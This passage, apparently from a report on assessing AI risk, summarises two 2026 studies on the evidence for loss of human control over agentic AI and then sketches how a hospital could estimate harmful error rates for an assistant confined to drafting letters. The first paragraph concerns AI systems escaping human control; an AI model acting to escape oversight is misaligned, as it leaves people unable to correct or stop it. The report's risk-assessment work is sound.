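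Analysts have even less data on a possible loss of human control over AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers systems methods for this problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the quality and direction of the evidence instead of estimating a probability. It calls loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, often because it comes from artificial tests. The rating does not mean that the risk is small, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

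A developer can get a usable operational profile for a general-purpose system by giving it a narrower job. If a hospital uses an assistant only to turn doctors' dictated notes into letters, it can sample the notes, count the harmful errors and check how many its staff catch. It could then use the three-term estimate again, treating unusual notes as the demands outside the limits and a human typist as the fallback. The result would apply only to that hospital's letters, and the hospital would need a new estimate before using the same assistant to help choose a patient's medicine.
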